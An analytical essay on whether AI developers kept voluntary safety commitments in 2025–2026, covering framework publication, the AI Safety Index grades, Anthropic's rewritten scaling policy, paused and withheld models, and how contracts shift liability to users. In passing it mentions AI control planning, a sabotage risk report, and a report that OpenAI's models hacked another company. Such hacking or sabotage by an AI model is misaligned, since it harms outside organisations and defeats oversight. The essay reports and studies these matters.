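In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including for "loss of control" dangers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's view that this may have broken the law as well as the promise. The group campaigns on the subject, and no court or regulator had ruled on its accusation when the article appeared. But the complaint is specific, and OpenAI could answer it by producing the assessments.

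Chinese developers publish far fewer safety results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models (1.1 per cent) had results at or before launch, when they would most help someone deciding whether to use the model.

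Few of these omissions broke a promise. Of the nine companies, only Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, and none signed the White House ones. The count also goes back to 2021, before either set of promises existed, and the companies may have tested models privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the count doesn't show how much better or worse they do. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches.

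### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul signatories had until the summit in France in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Their agreement, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, allowed them to change their approach to managing risks as the science developed if they publicly explained why, but they still had to meet the deadline.

Many developers did not deliver everything on time. Days after the summit, the Midas Project found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a simpler list of what each company has published. An earlier version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*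 had no framework from Nvidia and only a draft from xAI. Both companies later published full frameworks, which brought the total to twelve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still gave that figure in December 2025. The table shows the status of the twenty signatories in the later version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
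| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is stricter, counting eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour the commitment, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, but the companies with no framework at all also include one each from the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates.

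Publishing a framework takes little effort and is easy to check, yet 40 per cent of signatories had not fully done so more than nine months after the deadline. This suggests that some companies saw little to lose by ignoring the promise.

More recent evidence covers only some of the signatories. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the company records in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Those records list the frameworks at Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Anthropic's rating is based on its own answer to a survey. Outsiders can check a company's website for a framework, but they have to rely largely on the company to learn whether staff follow it.

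### The AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades how well companies manage risk, whether or not they promised to do so. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

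Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They judged companies against fixed standards but decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth zero.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
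|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
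| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in one passage of the results but a C in the table. The C matches its score, which is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

The grades are lowest for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities. No company did better than a D+, and six of the nine failed. The reviewers credited the three leading companies for their research but found that none had an explicit strategy.

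The reviewers' criticisms of testing are more concrete. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help, which gives fairly direct evidence of whether the model would help an attacker. Almost no company had its safety evaluations independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that its model had been in broad use inside the company before outsiders finished testing it, so any danger to the company, or from its staff's use of the model, had gone largely unassessed during that time.

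Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for its White House promise to share information, partly because it had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to its models. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. That February, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had shared information on threats and vulnerabilities with one another, but it did not disclose which members had done so or what kinds of incident they had covered.

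OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which appear in both assessments, scored between 67 and 83 per cent on the White House commitments but got grades between D+ and C+ in the index. These results are compatible because a company earns a point from Wang and colleagues for publishing a safety evaluation, while an expert reviewer for the index can read the same evaluation and find it too narrow. The index also covers later events, including the weakening of pause commitments at all four companies.

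The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the debate. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the previous edition, quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that US AI companies were less regulated than restaurants. When the 2026 edition came out, Tegmark said that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

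The institute's views also affect what the index measures. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The institute lists that statement among its own projects. The indicator probably made little difference to the grades. Of the nine companies' leaders, only Z.ai's chief executive signed, and Z.ai still got a D for information sharing, the area that includes the indicator.

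The institute chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They include well-known academics such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as well as Sneha Revanur, who heads the advocacy group Encode. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means that all the reviewers found a company mediocre or that they disagreed sharply. The broad ranking is more reliable than the exact grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well ahead of the rest, but the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to matter.

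Comparisons between countries need more care. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises partly because in China even draft regulations and non-binding technical standards influence what companies do. A Chinese company could therefore publish little about its safety policy and still do a good deal to satisfy its regulator. To account for this, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. The reviewers still criticised Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for leaving long-term safety strategy to the government.

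### Did the promises change what companies did?

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. To measure the effect of the White House commitments, researchers would need to compare signatories' behaviour before and after July 2023, preferably alongside similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories only once and had no comparison group. Their search for evidence also began at the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for work it had already done. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored better because their business practices already fitted the promises more closely.

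The promises appear to have had some effect. The Frontier Model Forum published technical reports intended partly to help companies comply, and Anthropic set up a web page that shows what it has done on each of its commitments. Some people told Transformer in 2024 that the promises were a good first step that let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. This suggests that some companies took the promises seriously enough to organise work around them, though it doesn't establish that any particular model became safer.

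An effect is easier to detect with the Seoul commitments because they set a deadline for a visible act, publishing a framework. The promise can't explain the earliest frameworks, since Anthropic published its own eight months before the summit. It more plausibly explains the frameworks of companies that had none when they signed. Nvidia and xAI finished theirs after METR had publicly listed Nvidia's as missing and xAI's as a draft, so outside attention may have helped too.

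The more recent evidence makes it harder to tell why developers acted. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. A company that improves its framework in 2026 may be keeping a promise, preparing for regulation, or both.

Among the companies in the index that have no framework, two that signed at Seoul got the same grades for safety frameworks as two that did not. Z.ai signed and Alibaba Cloud did not, and both got a D-. Mistral signed and DeepSeek did not, and both got an F. Four companies are too few to establish a pattern.

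## What happened when promises became expensive?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, as its models approached a threshold that would have brought new obligations. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also left themselves room to do less if rivals did less. Yet developers made some large sacrifices that year. Anthropic kept a valuable model off the open market and refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI interrupted work on its most advanced model.

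### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force until February 2026, described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A footnote contained an exception, though many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

Williams and Freund, who write for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, traced how the exception grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The October 2024 version covered a much more ordinary situation, in which another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would press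 the US government to act.

Anthropic also relaxed smaller requirements that proved awkward. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that a tight schedule led to rushed, poorer tests, but few regulated companies can extend a deadline after missing it.

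Anthropic dropped a more substantial promise with less publicity. In 2023 it had promised to define the safeguards for its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but had not defined the ASL-4 safeguards, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4, although it had not published the detailed warning tests it once promised. The change did not appear in the main list of versions on its website, so readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find it.

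The policy did change what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It kept its promise while the cost was, by its own account, reasonable.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The main change was to separate what the company would do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do.

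| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic starts with strong safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts with weaker ones and may raise them |
| Protecting model weights from states | Required at a later threshold | A recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
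| Automated AI research | A case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, with safety goals to pursue and no promise to make that case |
| Future safeguards | Safety levels fixed in advance | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports tied largely to particular models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |

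Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead, and the commitment lapses if it loses that lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic has yet to match them. In these situations a delay is least likely to let a careless rival get ahead, so Anthropic kept its promise where it had the least to lose by pausing.

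The timing is uncomfortable for Anthropic. The company had concluded, with some hesitation, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one that applies to a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it released the previous model. But it escaped the duty to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level just as that duty was close to taking effect.

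### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise was the collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was acting on consequences it expected to face.

The tests had also proved less decisive than Anthropic had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models exist. This uncertainty weakened the hope that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act. Anthropic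 added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that it could not achieve some of the highest safeguards alone. It cited a report from RAND, a research organisation, that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Another argument was that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would bring expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a good objection to any policy in which a developer judges its own models. Removing the consequence is one remedy, but having somebody else make the judgement would also work. Anthropic recognises this, since version 3.0 recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

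Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. A company that broke a pause commitment would have faced scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They think a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable danger and justifies deployment anyway will not provoke the same reaction, so Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

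They became more positive because they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic had kept the old promise, it could have either paused and fallen behind, or used its exception and told everyone that its models added little to the existing risk. They preferred an open admission. They also valued the Risk Reports, because models can be dangerous inside a company before anyone outside can use them, and they noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

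Their approval depends heavily on that guess about what Anthropic would have done. If there was even a modest chance of a real pause, the public lost more than they acknowledge. The Risk Reports also replace a promise about conduct with one about disclosure, and outsiders have limited ways to check the reports. Anthropic must get an external review only when a model is highly capable and the public version of the report is heavily redacted, and Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions apply.

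### Revisions since February

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. In April it stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, a change it described as mostly clarification. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which is a statement of attitude rather than a commitment.

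Some of the other changes strengthened outside oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, gained the power to request external reviews and to approve the reviewers. But the July version also narrowed Anthropic's promise to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. The company now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the material is very sensitive. Employees are among the few people who could notice a misleading report, so this is a loss even if the reason is sound.

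Anthropic has met some goals that it said were not binding. It had planned to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of attacking its biological and chemical safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on 6 October. However, the company assessed its own work, and it had a self-interested reason to pursue the goal anyway, because better testing also improves its product.

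### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's competitors had begun to attach conditions to their frameworks a year earlier.

| Company | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | February 2025 | It stops development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and it cannot reduce the risk |
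| OpenAI | April 2025 | It "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

OpenAI limited its exception more than Google DeepMind did. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Meta's condition did not mention rivals, but the word "uniquely" may have had a similar effect. If a competitor already sold a model that could help cause the same catastrophe, Meta's model would arguably not be unique.

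These exceptions make some sense for misuse. A terrorist who can get help from one company's model gains little from a second, so the second company's safeguards protect few people. The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a developer loses control of its own model, that adds to any danger its rivals have created. In both cases, the company itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it would save money by deciding they are not.

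### Military use and the Pentagon dispute

Several developers also withdrew promises about military work. OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted that phrase but kept a ban on using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. In November 2024 Meta exempted US national security agencies and their contractors from its ban on military uses of its Llama models. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That summer the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

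The companies dropped these bans when defence work was becoming a substantial market, as we would expect from the argument about costs. They may also have sincerely changed their minds. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security. Many people with no financial stake in the matter hold the same view.

Anthropic kept its ban on using its tools for domestic surveillance or autonomous lethal activities under much heavier pressure. On 24 February 2026, the day it dropped the pause commitment, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of the week to relax these restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, which threatened its sales to defence contractors.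 The company went to court. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported that the dispute was still unresolved in mid-November.

This is the clearest case of a developer keeping an expensive promise. The restrictions existed before the ultimatum, and the pressure came from a government with many ways to punish the company. The refusal also protected Anthropic's reputation with staff and customers who cared about the issue. The contract was worth at most $200 million to a company that raised $65 billion from investors in a single funding round that year. Losing it also did less harm than a pause would have in one important respect, because it did not delay Anthropic's next model relative to its rivals'.

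### Holding back models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at hacking, and limited access to just over 40 organisations. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reported that the model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system, and wrote a working attack on it without help. The model also found a flaw in a popular piece of video software, on a line of code that an automated tool had tested five million times. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that an Anthropic official expected other companies to have similar models in six to 18 months. The restriction gave defenders some time to repair their software first.

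Amodei later told Reuters that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", a remark that Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) repeats. According to AInauten's *Too powerful for the public*, sceptics thought the restriction was hype to attract investment. Both could be right, because a company that calls its product too powerful to sell gets a lot of free advertising but also gives up sales while rivals catch up. The choice also gave Anthropic power over others. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argued in June that deciding who may use the most capable models is a new kind of influence for a private company.

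Anthropic's policy did not require it to hold the model back. Earlier versions had listed hacking as a capability under assessment but set no formal threshold for it, and version 3.0 had removed the listing six weeks before. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but weak evidence that written promises make it do so. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

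OpenAI came closer to following a rule it had set in advance. Its framework includes a "critical" level of danger, and in August it paused parts of its work on a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities. Axios suggested in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model for that reason. Training stopped for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September.

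On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical threshold and that it would soon release the model broadly, initially reserving its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). At the end of the month it halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). These interruptions count in favour of self-regulation, but they were short and followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, so it had good reason to look careful.

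That August, Anthropic did not plan to release an internal system it called "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk of serious harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Withholding a product while continuing to use and improve it costs the company sales but largely preserves its competitive position.

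At the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the first stage of training its next one by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei calls the delays costly. Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in October, and quotes a critic who thought the company was presenting a missed schedule as restraint. According to the prospectus, the reason for that postponement was to better protect the model's weights, which is a safety measure and also protects the company's most valuable property.

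In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. It is short compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose on everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much more delay Anthropic thinks it could accept if its rivals had to wait too.

### The criticism of November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and objected to the loss of its commitment to pause. The Center also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The signatories included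 two Nobel laureates, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, as well as people who want AI to develop faster. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a competitor.

Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National's request for comment. In his essay 12 days later, Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In an October exchange with Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, he had given examples that included the Mythos delay, the Pentagon dispute and strict filtering of biology questions. Calvin's counterexamples included version 3.0, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who described the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), accepted that Amodei's examples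 had cost the company a good deal, but thought that circumstances had forced the company to act in several of them.

Fears inside the companies became public on 24 November, when Axios, citing more than two dozen people, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profit first, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when ...", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders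 can't tell how common these views are. Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic announced that it had paused general releases, which suggests that the concern extended beyond a few junior staff.

Even a new and popular promise was soon kept only in part. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access. By December, Mowshowitz judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the companies had let evaluators in but given them less access than promised, largely because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

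### Is changing a promise different from breaking it?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He grants that readers could easily think the company was binding itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance but says it broke promises that people had relied on.

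Karnofsky is right about the text. Anthropic followed its own procedure and changed the rule before it had to stop a model. That is better than secretly ignoring the rule, because legislators and rivals know where they stand and can respond. But the procedure allows Anthropic to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so nobody is entitled to advance warning. Someone who joined the company because of the 2023 wording, or opposed a law because of it, can't take that decision back. Announcing the removal of the pause commitment also doesn't make the people it was meant to protect any safer. Anthropic's openness is a reason to believe what it says about its current plans, but it gives little reason to rely on those plans lasting.

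The prediction that expensive promises would fail first was therefore largely right about pause commitments, the most expensive kind, but too pessimistic about how companies would behave. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up sales and time in 2026, and Anthropic defied its own government. But apart from the Pentagon restrictions and OpenAI's critical threshold, they were mostly making new decisions rather than keeping earlier promises, and they chose how long each delay would last. Amodei still offers a pause of a sort, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This commitment depends on what the company believes, whereas the old one depended on test results that an outsider might at least ask to see.

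## How does responsibility pass from developers to users?

Developers pass responsibility to users mostly through contracts. In these, developers tell customers to check what the model produces, limit what the developer will pay if something goes wrong, and can make business customers cover claims brought by other people. On-screen warnings and the way engineers divide up their work have a similar effect. Some of this is fair, since users make real choices and a business usually knows its own customers better than the developer does. But the contracts also shift responsibility for flaws in the model, which often only the developer can fix.

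### One harm, four layers

Suppose a company sells an app for people who sleep badly, and the app's assistant runs on another company's model. A customer asks whether he can take a herbal supplement with his anxiety medication. The assistant wrongly tells him that the combination is safe, and he ends up in hospital.

In a similar real case, the family of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose at 19, sued OpenAI in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to take kratom, a supplement, with the anxiety drug Xanax, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not a substitute for medical care and that the company had since updated the version he used. Nelson used OpenAI's own product, so there was no app company between him and the developer. In the invented case, each layer could have acted differently.

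| Layer | Could it foresee the harm? | Could it prevent the harm? | What would it probably pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Only in the most general way | Hardly, short of cutting off the developer | Almost certainly nothing |
| Developer | Yes, as a type of mistake, because people ask chatbots about medicines | Yes, for every app at once, by training and testing the model on drug interactions | Little to the app company under their contract, perhaps more if the customer sues it directly |
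| App company (the deployer) | Yes, quite specifically, because people who sleep badly often take medication | Yes, by blocking such questions or sending them to a pharmacist | Probably the first to face a claim |
| Customer (the user) | He knows what he takes, but not that the answer is wrong | Yes, by asking a pharmacist | He bears the injury and must sue to recover anything |

No party has all the information. The developer knows how it tested the model but not which medicines this customer takes, and the customer doesn't know how reliable the model is on drug interactions. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what each company can see its "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with in turn, but may know nothing about the companies beyond them.

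The harm may also come from two choices that would be harmless alone. For example, the developer may have trained the model to give long, careful answers about medicines, while the app company told it to be brief and reassuring. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that risks of this kind may not appear until somebody uses the finished system. It adds that suppliers often withhold what they know about risks, probably for commercial reasons, so the business at the end of the chain may not know which risks it is supposed to manage.

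### What the contracts say

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January and cover individuals in most countries, with a separate version for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Under the general version, users must "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" for their use case, and they use any output at their "sole risk". OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or the user's fees for the previous 12 months. If a court upheld that limit, someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if their hospital bill was higher.

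The terms also require private arbitration for most disputes, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account. They bar class actions, in which many people sue together, so a small claim may not be worth pursuing. Businesses must also indemnify OpenAI, which means covering OpenAI's losses and legal costs if someone else sues over their use of the service.

Anthropic's *commercial terms*, which apply to businesses, say that factual statements from its models "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". The business must pass this warning on to its users, and Anthropic's *k12 terms*, for schools, contain the same requirement. The sleep app's customer could therefore see the developer's warning even though he has never read the contract that requires it.

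Anthropic also caps its liability to a business customer at the previous 12 months' fees and excludes losses such as lost profits, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas also reports that the customer covers claims against Anthropic that arise from the customer's data or breaches of Anthropic's policies. The cap does not apply to these indemnities.

Suppose the AI developer behind the sleep app uses similar terms, the app company pays it $30,000 a year, and the injured man wins $2 million from the app company. The app company could recover at most $30,000 from the developer, and it or its insurer would have to pay the other $1.97 million. If the man sued the developer instead, the limit wouldn't bind him, because he never signed that contract. But if the app company had broken the developer's usage policy, the developer could use the indemnity to ask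 the app company to cover the loss.

These terms aren't unique to AI. Cobbe and colleagues cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who observed in the 1990s that software companies claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming responsibility for what those products did. There is a reasonable commercial case for some limit on responsibility. A developer that sells a general tool for $20 a month can't know whether the buyer will use it to plan a holiday or a merger, and if it insured every use, it would have to charge everyone more. The limit is harder to defend when the loss comes from a defect the developer knew about.

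Small customers usually have to accept the developer's terms as they are. Cobbe and colleagues explain that these customers depend on the developer more than it depends on them. An app may not work without one developer's model, but the developer has many other customers and can do without one. The developer can also change the terms or withdraw the service.

Developers accept some risks on their customers' behalf. Anthropic will defend businesses against intellectual property lawsuits over authorised use of its models, according to ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic*. ConductAtlas found similar provisions at 228 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Developers have a commercial reason to offer this protection, because businesses might hesitate to buy a model without it, but people injured by a customer's chatbot have no such bargaining power.

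### Rules and warnings for users

Usage policies list what customers may not do with a model. OpenAI's terms forbid harmful or illegal uses, and specifically forbid using output about a person to make credit, employment, medical or similar decisions about them. These rules inform customers and help the developer defend itself, as do the lists of inappropriate uses that the White House signatories promised.

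The line under ChatGPT's chat window reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that this shifts the job of checking answers to users while the product encourages them to trust it. Chatbots tend to sound confident even when they are wrong, and a study cited in the essay found that AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 per cent of the time. The essay makes a similar complaint about companion apps. Character.ai reminds users that they are not talking to a real person, and Replika warns that its AI is not equipped to give advice, though people do ask these apps for it.

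The essay doesn't test whether such warnings change what people do. The warnings are accurate and cost almost nothing to add, so a developer would be wrong to leave them out. But a warning only helps a person who can act on it. A lawyer can look up a case a chatbot has cited, and Maitra and colleagues accept that courts have rightly penalised lawyers who didn't. The man with the sleep app asked his question because he didn't know the answer. He could ring a pharmacist, but then the assistant would have saved him no trouble, and its confident reply gave him little reason to do so.

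OpenAI's *service terms* require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify the information and to exercise independent judgement about patients. Clinicians have the training to do this, but whether they have the time depends on their employer, which may have bought the product to save time.

### How engineers divide responsibility

Responsibility can also move down the supply chain without a written clause. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents. Nearly all recognised that AI could cause harm, but they usually thought somebody outside their own team should deal with it.

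Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. An engineer can use a part without knowing how it works, and can build one without knowing who will use it. This makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat the people who build the parts they use, and the people who use the parts they build, as outside their concern.

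The interviewees gave different reasons depending on where they worked in the chain. One who worked far from any final product compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment, which a buyer then uses to make gun barrels. Another had assembled a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He didn't think correcting its biases was his job and said the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. A technical lead who worked closer to the user, at a company that made virtual reality software for defence customers, was glad that programme managers dealt with those customers for him.

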